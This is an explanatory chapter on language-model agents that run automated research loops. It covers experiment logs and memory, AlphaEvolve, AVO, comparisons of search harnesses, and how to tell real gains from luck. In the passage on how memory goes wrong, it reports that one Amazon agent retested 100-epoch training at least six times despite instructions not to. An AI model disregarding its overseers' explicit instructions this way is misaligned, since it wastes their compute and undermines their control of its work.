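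A null result is a score close to the old one in a test precise enough to detect a useful gain. The loop should then drop the idea and lower its estimate of how much similar ideas would help. If the experiment removed a component and the score stayed the same, the loop can delete that component.

A harmful change, one that makes the score clearly worse, shows that the setting matters and often which way to move it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent improving an image classifier. Two increases in the learning rate had raised accuracy, but a third, to 0.004, lowered it by 0.55 percentage points, so the agent undid that increase.

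An underpowered test is too noisy or too short to detect the gain in question. Its score can look exactly like a null result, so the log has to include the noise level to distinguish the two. The same agent accepted one change for a gain of 0.01 points and, two experiments later, rejected another for a loss of 0.01 points. On the standard CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, each difference amounts to a single image. The agent should have logged both results as "undecided" and either repeated the runs or left the question open.

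Wang (2026) builds such distinctions into the record of each failed attempt in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. A second agent, which did not run the attempt, fills in a form with fixed options. It records whether the code, the method or the hypothesis failed, and whether the failure is local, holds only under certain conditions or is general. It also records how firmly the evidence contradicts the idea, and whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. The next research agent must accept or reject each record and explain why before it proposes anything.

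### What the loop writes down

The simplest memory is a raw log with one line per experiment. Naeem, Kabir and colleagues used one in *ARES-LSHADE* (2026), where a loop redesigned part of a numerical optimiser for a competition with 24 test functions. Before each proposal, the language model received the current code, the latest results and the last twenty log entries. Each entry had a name, the number of functions solved, a status and a short description. The model also updated a document of insights as it went.

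In about 30 experiments, the loop went from 14 solved functions to 16 or 17, then stalled. It kept proposing similar designs, and the same six functions stayed unsolved. The researchers examined those six and found that on one of them, all 31 repeat runs had ended exactly 5.0 away from the right answer. The optimiser was evidently getting stuck in the same local minimum every time. A count of solved functions doesn't give later experiments that information. But better notes might not have been enough, since the loop could edit only one component, and the researchers' own remedy left the same six functions unsolved.

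A structured log entry includes the reasoning behind an experiment by recording the hypothesis, the exact change, the predicted result and the actual result. In the specialist-agent study, each agent has to submit a one-sentence hypothesis and the change in score it expects. Writing these down in advance matters because an agent can make a later explanation fit any result. Suppose an agent predicts that a faster attention method will lower BPB because the model will see more text. If training speeds up but BPB doesn't fall, the agent was right about the speed but wrong that the extra text would lower BPB.

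Safdar and Saadeldin's agent fills in a template with seven fields: a title, the motivation, the literature behind the idea, the change, the computing budget, the result and the status. It writes everything except the outcome before the run. The researchers briefly dropped the template to reduce the amount of text and report that decisions became measurably worse, but they give no figures. Neither study tests whether writing down a prediction helps.

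As entries accumulate, the agent needs a shorter document that synthesizes their findings. In *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the language model rewrites its notebook after every experiment. For each approach, the notebook records the idea, the details that mattered, the lesson and the most useful open question. The complete log stays on disk. Before each proposal, the model can consult it up to five times to list all the scores, read an earlier program or read the evaluator's full feedback on one.

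On 49 open-ended programming problems scored out of 100, LabBook beat the best of three evolutionary systems by 6.1 points with one language model and 6.9 points with another, at matched cost. Those systems differ from LabBook in more than their memory, so a test on a single routing task is more informative about memory. The full system scored 0.9935 on that task. It scored 0.9091 without the notebook and 0.6665 without look-ups, which is no better than independent attempts with no memory (0.6667). Putting the entire history in the prompt gave 0.8777 at more than twice the cost. On this task, the notebook helped only when the model could also look up the experiments behind it, but one task is weak evidence for a general rule.

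A hypothesis tree arranges findings by idea instead of by date. "Change the batch size" might be one branch, with each tested size below it, so an agent can quickly see when a whole family of changes has failed. The agents in the specialist study receive such a tree and a short list of patterns that have failed in their own area. The agent in charge of small settings must also count how many of its recent trials changed the setting it wants to change. If there are more than five, it must try something else.

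A lineage of code changes records which version each candidate came from, which matters because the same edit can fail on one version and succeed on another. The specialist agents can read earlier successful versions, compare any two, and restart from one that is not the current best. In *Organon* (2026), an agent that could redesign its own search procedure moved towards this kind of memory without being told to. On one mathematical task, it replaced a fixed block of lessons with a view of each candidate's parent, grandparent, siblings and children. On another, it attached the measured score to every written report so that later agents could distinguish real gains from ideas that only sounded plausible.

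### Taking the memory away

The best controlled evidence on training loops comes from the specialist-agent study, published in May 2026. Its agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, submitted 1,197 experiments on three tasks, and no person chose or repaired an experiment during the search. They raised CORE from 0.1618 to 0.2244 on nanochat and cut training time by 4.6% on a small image-classification task. The third task was Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, with ten minutes each for training and evaluation on eight H100 processors. The agents lowered BPB from 1.0810 to 1.0722 in 900 experiments on this task.

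The researchers then repeated the first 200 Parameter Golf experiments without the shared record. The agents no longer saw earlier hypotheses, scores, failures or crash messages, and the harness blocked attempts to open the files that held them. They still had the best code so far, its score and their original instructions, so the loop could still build on its successes. In two further runs, the researchers kept the record but replaced the ten specialists (one for architecture, one for the optimiser and so on) with ten identical agents in one run and a single agent in the other.

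| Agents | Shared record | Best BPB | Improvements in 200 trials | Trials over the evaluation time limit | Near-duplicate proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | Yes | 1.0731 | 16 | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| Ten specialists | No | 1.0774 | 3 | 61.5% | 2.0% |
| Ten identical agents | Yes | 1.0745 | 10 | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| One agent | Yes | 1.0754 | 14 | – | 10.1% |

Without the record, the specialists found their third and last improvement at experiment 75, then ran another 125 experiments. Near-duplicates made up 2.0% of proposals with or without the record, so its benefit seems to have come from helping agents generalise, as in the example of the ten families, rather than from preventing repeats. The best version already took almost the full ten minutes allowed for evaluation, so any idea that added evaluation work was likely to exceed the limit. Only agents with the record could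 learn this from other agents' failures.

The ten identical agents had the record and still exceeded the limit in 59% of trials, which complicates this explanation. The record seems to have prevented overruns only when the agents also had distinct roles. Each arrangement ran only once, so luck may account for some of the differences. The control removed successes and failures together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the failures.

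In two cases, a later agent repaired a near miss instead of discarding it. Experiment 587 on Parameter Golf added a new term to the model's objective during evaluation and got a good score, 1.07243, but its file was 2,056 bytes too large. Because the exact excess was in the log, a later agent could keep the idea, save the bytes elsewhere and reach 1.07225 within the limit. On the image task, a fast candidate reached 95.956% accuracy, just short of the required 96%. A later agent kept its settings, halved the warm-up and passed at 96.008%. The difference is small enough that luck could have decided which candidate passed.

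### Failures compared with successes

Wang tried to measure separately how much recorded failures and recorded successes help agents. Agents first explored several equations that describe waves and shocks, producing a bank of 43 failure records and 15 success records. Other agents then worked on three new problems about a related system. They solved none without the bank, one with the successes alone, and all three with the failures alone or with the full bank. Wang argues that a method that works on one equation often breaks on the next, while a warning about where it breaks remains useful. But the test included only three problems, and the failure bank was almost three times as large as the success bank, so its size may have mattered as much as its content.

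Wang also tested retries on scientific coding tasks. A fresh attempt with no memory passed 31.6% of them, the same as the first attempt. Providing one structured failure record raised the rate to 36.8%. After three failed rounds, a record distilled from all of them gave 47.4%, while the raw code and error output gave 44.7%. The percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, so the difference between the last two would be a single task. The distilled record's firmer advantage is that it was 28% shorter.

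*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) found that an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation, rather than research, performed best when it stored both its successes and corrections of its failures. It succeeded in 61% of tasks without memory, 87% with only successes stored, 84% with only corrections, and 96% with both. No comparable test exists for the training loops described here.

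### Two long deployments

Amazon's twelve-week trial of autoresearch ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of a book-recommendation pipeline. The first part places every book in a 128-dimensional space so that books bought by the same customers lie close together. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. The score was how often a book's six nearest neighbours included the customer's next purchase. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work. The loop averaged 6.18% across eleven evaluation dates, 1.63 times the engineers' result, and reached 6.90% on its best date, 1.82 times their result.

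The second part sorts books into nested groups. Its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes, and its score for similarity among books in the same group rose from 0.348 to 0.735. In both parts, a file of instructions and findings was passed from one run to the next. In the second part, a researcher maintained this file by hand.

Chandran and colleagues conclude that this memory made repeated failures rarer but did not eliminate them. But they had no comparison run without the memory, so the 1.82-fold gain is evidence only for the system as a whole. They break the gain down by component by comparing successive stages of one campaign, and they acknowledge that this comparison is observational.

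An August 2026 architecture study by Safdar and Saadeldin followed a single agent over ten weeks, through about 100 experiments and 2,400 hours of processor time. The agent had to design an image classifier without the usual attention between different parts of the image. It changed one thing at a time and read its log at the start of each session. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%.

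Memory can't have contributed to the largest gain, because the first experiment produced 21.4 of the 26.9 points. The agent accepted 9 of its first 13 changes but only 6 of the next 29, even though it had far more failures to learn from by then. Accuracy began to rise again when the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code. Later, on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it accepted only 2 of 18 changes. The run shows in detail how an agent uses its log, but it can't show how much the log helped, because there was no version without a memory for comparison, there was only one run, and several conditions changed at once between phases.

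### How memory goes wrong

An experiment log can grow too long for the model to use effectively. When this happened to Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, they had it write a synthesis of "empirical laws" and regenerate it from time to time. The first Amazon system showed its agent only the most recent summaries in full, which keeps the prompt short but means the agent can lose track of older failures.

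A loop may also store results without ever reading them. Yuan and colleagues point out that many evolutionary systems keep every program but show the language model only a few successful ancestors, so an informative failure may never appear in a later prompt. Sequential Search, one of the systems in *Auto-Research Arena*, does read its failed attempts. During the second phase of the architecture study, the researchers had to add a rule requiring the agent to read the whole log at the start of each session.

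An agent that can see a lesson from earlier experiments may still not act on it. The instructions for Amazon's second system stated that training for 100 epochs (100 passes through the data) caused overfitting and that the agent should not test it again. The agent tested it at least six times, arguing each time that the context was now different. In the first system, about five experiments repeated configurations already recorded as failures, and each repeat took 9 to 19 hours. The single agent on Parameter Golf also had access to its record, yet it submitted 32 edits that failed before training could begin, all to the same group of optimiser coefficients.

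Sometimes, however, the context really is different enough to reverse a lesson. On CIFAR-10, the architecture agent raised accuracy by 0.68 points by turning off Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and with a network almost four times as large, turning Mixup back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. A permanent ban on Mixup would have ruled out this gain. Two other lessons also reversed. The agent had carried over its old settings and retested them only after the researchers told it to retune for the new scale.

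The log therefore needs to record the conditions under which a lesson held, such as the dataset, the model size and the length of training. An agent that wants to repeat a failure should have to name the condition that has changed. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) defines a "repeated-bad rate" as the share of proposals that repeat a rejected change, with the same target and mechanism, without a new reason to expect a better result. Under that definition, retesting Mixup on a harder dataset is legitimate, but a sixth attempt at 100 epochs counts as a repeat unless the agent gives a new reason for it.

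Lessons also become outdated when the system around them changes. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a research agent for recommendation systems that keeps a playbook of operational failures and their remedies. The paper reports that the number of repairs per experiment fell as the playbook grew, jumped when the underlying model changed, and fell again as the playbook came to cover the new model's failures. This pattern is consistent with the playbook helping, but there was no run without it for comparison.

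*Experience Rot* (2026) measured the harm from outdated experience on general agent tasks, such as scheduling an event. Agents whose own earlier experience was out of date succeeded 46% of the time. When researchers wrote the earlier history instead, success was 58%, rising to 88% if the history included a step that checked the stored result, because the agents copied the check. The paper did not test research loops, but the results suggest that they should store the method of verification along with the lesson. The results also suggest that tests with handwritten histories can make an agent's memory look safer than it is.

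Finally, an agent can become fixed on one hypothesis. In the second and third phases of the architecture study, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never returned to an abandoned branch. On ImageNet, a form of attention that needs less computation gave a gain of 0.26 points, and the next five experiments were all variations on it that failed. The agent called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", yet its next proposal was another variation. After a bold idea failed, it also kept to small changes for several experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the constant extension of the current best design mainly to the keep-or-discard rule, which retains only one design at a time. They attribute the small changes after a bold failure to the agent itself, because the workflow allowed it to try another bold idea. They suggest retaining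 several designs at once and reserving some experiments for untried mechanisms, but they did not test either.

Amazon's first system used a second agent, the Criticizer, to break such fixations. It read the history only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments, then wrote a few sentences suggesting a different part of the design space. After one such stall, at 5.48%, it wrote that the problem was the input data, not the model, and told the main agent to describe each book by the books bought with it. Three experiments later, the score was 5.98%. No parallel run continued from 5.48% without the Criticizer, so the main agent might have made the same change by itself.

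## Running many lines of search at once

The basic keep-or-discard rule works as long as some single edit improves the current program, but it fails when reaching a better program requires first accepting a worse one.

### Why a single line gets stuck

Suppose that a training program has an optimiser and a learning rate that suits it. A different optimiser would work better, but only with a much smaller learning rate. The four combinations have these BPB scores:

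| | Current learning rate | Smaller learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current optimiser | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| New optimiser | 0.996 | 0.975 |

A loop that makes one edit at a time starts at 0.990. It tries the new optimiser, gets 0.996 and reverts the edit. It then tries the smaller learning rate, gets 0.998 and reverts that too. Each edit on its own makes the score worse, so the loop never reaches 0.975. Researchers call such a point a local optimum.

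The loop could make both edits in one candidate, and a language model may well propose this, since different optimisers are known to need different learning rates. But combinations multiply quickly. Twenty possible edits make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

The loop could also keep the worse version for a while and build on it. Suppose it keeps the four best new versions after each round and tries every remaining edit on each of them. It then finds the right set of three edits within 20 + 76 + 72 = 168 experiments, as long as the versions leading to that set are always among the four it keeps. A loop that keeps many versions therefore needs a way to choose which of the worse ones to keep.

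### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a database of programs. A person starts it by supplying a first program, marking the parts that may change and writing an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The first program can be crude as long as it runs.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws a parent program to edit from the database, along with several other programs that serve as examples. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, the instructions and any background material, such as a relevant paper. A language model then writes the edit as a list of replacements, each giving the exact passage to find and the new code to put in its place. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones.

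The evaluator can run tests on the new program in stages, starting with those that need the least computing. A full evaluation may take around 100 hours. If a one-hour test eliminates 90 of every 100 candidates, evaluating all 100 takes 1,100 hours instead of 10,000. But the early tests also eliminate any program that does badly on small cases, even if it would do well on large ones.

Promising programs go back into the database with their scores and outputs, and later cycles can use them as parents or examples. Many cycles run at the same time, so the system can propose new programs while a slow evaluation is still running.

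If AlphaEvolve drew only the top scorers from its database as parents, the population would soon consist of closely related programs. It borrows from two older methods to prevent this. MAP-Elites sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each type, even if its score is poor overall. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as sorting features. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve mostly separately, so one early success can't take over the whole population. In the example above, the version with the new optimiser could survive at 0.996 as the best of its type, and a later cycle could give it the smaller learning rate.

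### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. Such methods also work on blocks of larger matrices, so if the 4×4 case takes $r$ multiplications, the number of operations for $n \times n$ matrices grows as $n^{\log_4 r}$. Going from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792.

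AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It scored each version of the program by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how many random seeds reached that number. The final program took 15 successive changes. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it, so the result is exact.

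Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon found a change of coordinates that turns the method into an equivalent one with only rational coefficients. This matters because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, which would cancel the saving on real matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, then found a variant that has smaller rounding errors but takes about a fifth more operations.

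The same papers also qualify the claim that AlphaEvolve was first. Someone else had already announced a similar result, although that method has no version without complex numbers. For arithmetic with only two elements, an earlier Google DeepMind system had reached 47 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve's results at Google have had more practical effect. Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines, wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has processor time free, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If $c$ is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory, then

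$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job would use 20% of both scores −2.4. One where it would use 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. The formula thus favours machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly. It beat the existing formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average.

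AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for dividing up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The researchers used half of the matrix shapes that engineers work with for the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

These gains held up outside the search, so the system as a whole clearly works. The evidence for keeping a diverse population is weaker. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that always gave the language model the original program, so it could not build on any success. This version did much worse on both test problems. A fairer test of diversity would compare AlphaEvolve with a loop that builds on its single best program, but they did not include one.

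Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's first year, reports that by May 2026 Google was routinely using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut the amount of extra data that Google's Spanner database writes by 20%, and improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update does not compare any of these gains with what a simpler loop would have achieved.

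Outside customers now use AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the database and the prompt-building software, but customers must design their own evaluator. *CodeEvolve* (2025) shows that the general approach also works without Google. Its open, island-based system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

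### Beams, trees and teams

Beam search keeps a fixed number of versions. In each round, it makes a few edits to each, pools the old and new versions, and keeps the best. It is easy to run in parallel, but the versions it keeps can become near-copies of each other because the basic rule doesn't reward diversity.

Tree search keeps every version and can return to any of them. It needs a rule for choosing where to continue, and one common rule, PUCT, gives each version $v$ the priority

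$$Q(v) + k\,P(v)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(v)}$$

where $Q(v)$ is how well the search has done from that version (higher is better), $P(v)$ is an initial guess at its promise, $n(v)$ is how often the search has continued from it, $N$ is the total for all versions, and $k$ sets how much weight to give to neglected versions. Take $k = 1$, $P = 0.1$ for every version and $N = 25$. A version with $Q = 0.80$ that the search has tried 20 times gets a priority of 0.82. One with $Q = 0.70$ and a single try gets 0.95, so the search goes there next. If three more tries leave its $Q$ at 0.70, its priority drops to 0.81 and the search returns to the stronger version.

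In an agent team, each agent follows its own ideas and posts its results on a shared board, as the ten specialists on Parameter Golf did. A team can explore different directions without a formula that measures diversity, but only if the agents differ from one another.

### A full coding agent in place of one model call

In AlphaEvolve, the language model reads a prompt, writes one edit and is finished. It can't test the edit and correct it before the system scores it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, a system that NVIDIA released in March, replaced this single call with a coding agent. If $P_t$ is the set of programs and scores so far and $K$ a library of technical documents, the two designs produce the next candidate as follows:

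$$\text{AlphaEvolve: } c_{t+1} = \text{Generate}(\text{Sample}(P_t)), \qquad \text{AVO: } c_{t+1} = \text{Agent}(P_t, K, \text{evaluator})$$

AVO's agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, chooses which earlier versions and documents to read. It can edit, test and revise any number of times before it commits a new version, which must be correct and at least as fast as the best one so far.

AVO therefore follows a single line of versions, but it can get past some local optima because the keep-or-discard rule applies only to the versions it commits. In the optimiser example, the agent could switch to the new optimiser, see 0.996, lower the learning rate and commit only the result at 0.975.

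NVIDIA tested AVO on attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each piece of text to others. The two best attention programs for NVIDIA's newest processors were NVIDIA's own cuDNN and the open-source FlashAttention-4, both of which experts had spent months tuning. In seven days, AVO explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions of its program. On the type of attention that relates each piece of text only to earlier ones, the final version was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The researchers then tested it on 80 combinations of batch size, text length and attention type, most of which the search had never used. It beat cuDNN on 68 of them and FlashAttention-4 on 74.

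They also compared AVO with three evolutionary systems on other operations, allowing each about 11 hours per task. AVO's programs were about 31% faster on average than those of K-Search, the strongest of the three. Chen, Ye and colleagues attribute this lead to using a full agent, but another of their tests complicates that explanation.

AVO has a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, reviews the whole run and suggests new directions. Without it, the best program for one of the K-Search tasks took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4, both after 24 hours of search. That difference is much larger than AVO's 33% lead over K-Search on the same task, although the two comparisons used different time limits. Removing the technical documents raised the time only to 18.8 microseconds. There is only one result for each setting. Still, it seems that a capable agent following a single line of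 search also gets stuck, and that much of AVO's success came from the supervisor noticing this and redirecting the agent.

### Nine goals, seven harnesses

*Auto-Research Arena*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the University of California San Diego and Adobe, is the broadest comparison of search structures on training code. It starts from Karpathy's autoresearch but replaces the single aim of lowering BPB with nine goals. One is to shrink the model. Five concern training: the amount of text, the number of updates, the time, the computation per unit of text and the peak memory. The other three concern the finished model's memory per request, speed in generating text and speed in answering a long prompt.

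Each goal has the same form. For a candidate $c$ and goal $j$,

$$\text{minimise } \text{Target}_j(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{BPB}(c) < 1.05, \quad \text{Resources}_j(c) \le b_j$$

where $b_j$ sets limits on the other resources. When the goal is a smaller model, for example, training may not use more computation or memory than the reference program does. A candidate that breaks a limit doesn't count, however small it is. The BPB limit is slightly looser than the reference program's own score, which leaves some room for changes of design.

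Each search had a budget of 100 experiments, including the first run of the reference program and any crashes on the graphics processor. Each candidate trained for up to ten minutes. Six of the harnesses used a language model, and for every goal each ran once with Claude Opus 5 and once with GPT-6 Astra. The seventh method, TPE, adjusted a fixed list of settings.

The researchers wrote two of the harnesses themselves as simple baselines. Sequential Search keeps one program and tests one change at a time. Beam Search keeps up to four and tests two changes to each.

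The ratings below use the Elo system, as in chess. They come from comparing every pair of harnesses on each goal, with larger wins counting for more, and they average 1,500 within each model's group.

| Harness | How it organises the search | Rating with Opus 5 (experiments used) | Rating with GPT-6 Astra (experiments used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | team of agents | 1729 (85) | 1299 (30) |
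| Sequential Search | one program | 1688 (88) | 1702 (100) |
| Arbor | tree of hypotheses | 1632 (54) | 1460 (15) |
| GEAR | evolving population | 1622 (100) | 1835 (100) |
| Beam Search | up to four programs | 1439 (97) | 1423 (96) |
| Heuresis | archive that preserves diversity | 1350 (100) | 1281 (87) |
| TPE | fixed list of settings | 1039 (100) | – |

Sequential Search came second with both models. With GPT-6 Astra, AutoScientists dropped from first to fifth and GEAR took first place. Part of that drop may reflect fewer experiments, since AutoScientists used an average of only 30 of its 100. Arbor stopped even earlier but still came third with both models.

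TPE probably came last because it could only choose from a fixed list of settings, while several of Arena's goals reward changes that no such list contains. For example, one search produced a model that stores a single layer and applies it eight times, with separately learned strengths at each depth.

The success of Sequential Search is evidence against elaborate harnesses, and the strongest evidence comes from its comparison with Beam Search. The two methods differ mainly in how many programs they retain, yet Sequential Search did better on at least seven of the nine goals with each model. If local optima were the main obstacle, retaining four programs should have helped Beam Search.

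Sequential Search may avoid many local optima because separate agents propose, carry out and review each change, and one proposal can combine several edits. It can also accept a change that lowers BPB but leaves the target metric unchanged. For example, if a model's BPB falls from 1.049 to 1.040 at the same size, the loop is no closer to its goal, but it now has room to remove something in the next experiment and stay within Arena's limit on quality. This can help even a loop that keeps only one program avoid some local optima.

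Sequential Search's advantage over Beam Search also depends on the task. The researchers gave both harnesses 30 experiments to reduce model size and training memory under three BPB limits. Each harness won on one target at the loosest limit, 2.0. Sequential Search won on both at 1.05, and Beam Search won on both at the strictest limit, 1.02.

An elaborate harness can beat the simple loop when it suits the model. GEAR had the best result on seven of the nine goals with GPT-6 Astra, and AutoScientists had the best result on four of the nine with Opus 5. Someone who doesn't know in advance which harness will suit a new model is probably better off starting with Sequential Search and switching to a more complex system only if it does better on the same budget.

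The ratings are somewhat uncertain because each harness ran only once per goal and model, and every candidate trained once with the same random seed. In the 30-experiment test, the smallest model that Sequential Search found under the 1.05 limit had a BPB of 1.0497, so close to the limit that a different seed could have disqualified it. By the Elo formula, the 42-point gap between the top two harnesses with Opus 5 gives the leader only a 56% chance of winning a comparison, so their order could easily change in a second run. A more reliable result is that Sequential Search finished near the top across nine goals and two models.

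### Putting the discoveries together

The researchers also tested whether improvements found with ten-minute training runs would last over an hour of training. They first retrained six winning programs, unchanged, for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the reference program for 40 to 50 minutes, but by the end all six were behind, with BPB between 0.9365 and 0.9765 against 0.9295 for the reference. In at least two of them, the learning rate had fallen almost to zero before the half-hour mark, because the search had tuned the learning-rate schedule for a ten-minute run.

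The ideas held up better than the programs. The researchers compiled the discoveries from all the searches into a library and gave it to an agent with a new goal of lowering BPB with up to an hour of training per candidate. The best resulting program reached 0.9112 BPB on held-out text, compared with 0.9295 for the reference, with the same number of parameters. It used ten ideas that four harnesses had found while pursuing four different goals.

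This was a new search rather than a simple merger of ideas. None of the 56 valid candidates in its first round beat the reference, and some combinations did worse than the ideas they combined. Over six rounds, 203 of 305 valid candidates beat it, so the final gain doesn't depend on one lucky run. But the search ranked candidates by their results on the text that the researchers call held-out, so that text would usually be called validation data. The researchers also didn't run a search of equal size without the library, so an agent given 305 one-hour experiments might have found much of the improvement without it.

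### Speed against learning

Running experiments in parallel saves time, but the policy has to choose each experiment without the results of the others in its batch. Suppose every experiment has a 10% chance of improving the current program. A loop that runs 100 experiments one after another makes 10 improvements on average, each built on the last. A loop that runs them in ten batches of ten, and keeps only the best from each batch, has a 65% chance of an improvement per batch, so it makes 6.5 on average, but it finishes in a tenth of the time. If it ran for as long as the first loop, it would make 65 improvements from 1,000 experiments.

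Arena measures only one side of this trade-off because it counts experiments, not hours. At ten minutes each, 100 experiments take Sequential Search about 17 hours of training. Beam Search runs four at once and needs a little over 4 hours, but it uses up its 100 experiments in about a dozen rounds, so it has far fewer chances to learn. Beam Search might well have come out ahead with enough graphics processors and a deadline instead of a fixed number of experiments.

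Parallel lines can recover some of the lost learning by exchanging results. Chen, Ye and colleagues tested this by running eight copies of AVO for 32 hours on each of three tasks, either in isolation or sharing their programs and measurements every four hours. On all three tasks, the sharing group's best program ran in less time than the best from the isolated copies, by 4.0% to 12.6%, with the same total compute. There was only one sharing group per task.

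## How to tell a real gain from luck

The more experiments a loop runs, the more likely it is to find an improvement, but also to mistake a lucky run for one. A loop that keeps whatever scores best will eventually report progress even if none of its changes has any effect.

### A hundred useless changes

Suppose a loop scores its starting program once and then tries 100 changes that don't affect the trained model, such as renaming a variable. Each candidate gets one training run. Scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.001 BPB, so about two-thirds land within 0.001 of the true score. The loop keeps a candidate if it beats the best score so far.

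The first candidate beats the starting program half the time, because the two are equally good. The second has to beat two earlier scores, so its chance is one in three. The $k$-th candidate's chance is $1/(k+1)$, and the expected number of kept changes is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{101} = H_{101}-1 \approx 4.2$$

where $H_{101}$, the 101st harmonic number, is the sum of the fractions from 1/1 to 1/101. The lowest of 101 such scores lies on average 2.5 standard deviations below the true one, so the loop also reports that it has lowered BPB by about 0.0025. About half of its successes come in the first ten experiments, and its curve of best scores falls quickly and then flattens, just as it would if the loop were running out of good ideas.

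Diminishing returns in the best score so far are weak evidence of learning, because the same experiments in random order can produce a similar curve. Li fitted a smooth curve of diminishing returns to the best score so far in 3,003 of the collision-detection experiments and got an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. When Li shuffled those experiments into random orders, the average $R^2$ was still 0.81.

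The apparent gain from luck grows slowly as the number of experiments increases. Ten useless changes produce about two false successes and an apparent gain of 0.0016, while a thousand produce six or seven false successes and an apparent gain of 0.0032.

A loop could avoid comparing candidates with an old lucky score by rerunning the current best program beside each one. But a useless change would then win half the time. The loop would keep about 50 of the 100, with an average reported gain of 0.0011, and the reported gains in its log would total 0.056 BPB. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, saw this happen on a version of autoresearch for Apple computers, where a candidate that only renamed a variable beat a fresh run of the baseline 8 times in 20.

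The loop also keeps some slightly harmful changes. If each of the 100 changes really worsened BPB by 0.0005, the loop would still keep about 36 of them. Together they would worsen BPB by about 0.018, while the log would record each one as an improvement.

### The selection effect

A candidate's score is its true quality plus luck, so a loop that picks the best score picks partly for luck. Statisticians call the resulting disappointment the winner's curse. How much of a measured gain is real depends on how much the candidates truly differ compared with the noise. Let $\mu$ be the average true gain of the changes that a loop proposes, $s$ the standard deviation of those true gains, and $e$ the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gain. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true gain behind a measured gain $d$ is

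$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(d-\mu)$$

Suppose the average change makes BPB worse by 0.001, and $s$ and $e$ are both 0.001. A measured gain of 0.002 then suggests a true gain of only 0.0005. A measured gain below 0.001 suggests a true loss, so the loop should reject the change even if it scored better.

The average change a loop tries can realistically make results worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace, depending on the model and task.

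In these loops, most of the luck came from the choice of test questions. Each loop scored its rewrites on a small fixed selection set, and the researchers scored the final instruction on 600 held-out questions. The loop's own score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The effect was clearest when a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. Loops with 16 questions measured gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

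### Measure the noise first

The first remedy is to run the unchanged baseline several times with different seeds before the search begins, and then compare any later gain with the spread of those runs. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built this step into a loop that trains small neural networks to steer spacecraft. On their first task, meeting another spacecraft in orbit, the baseline network missed the target by 4.04 metres on average over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres.

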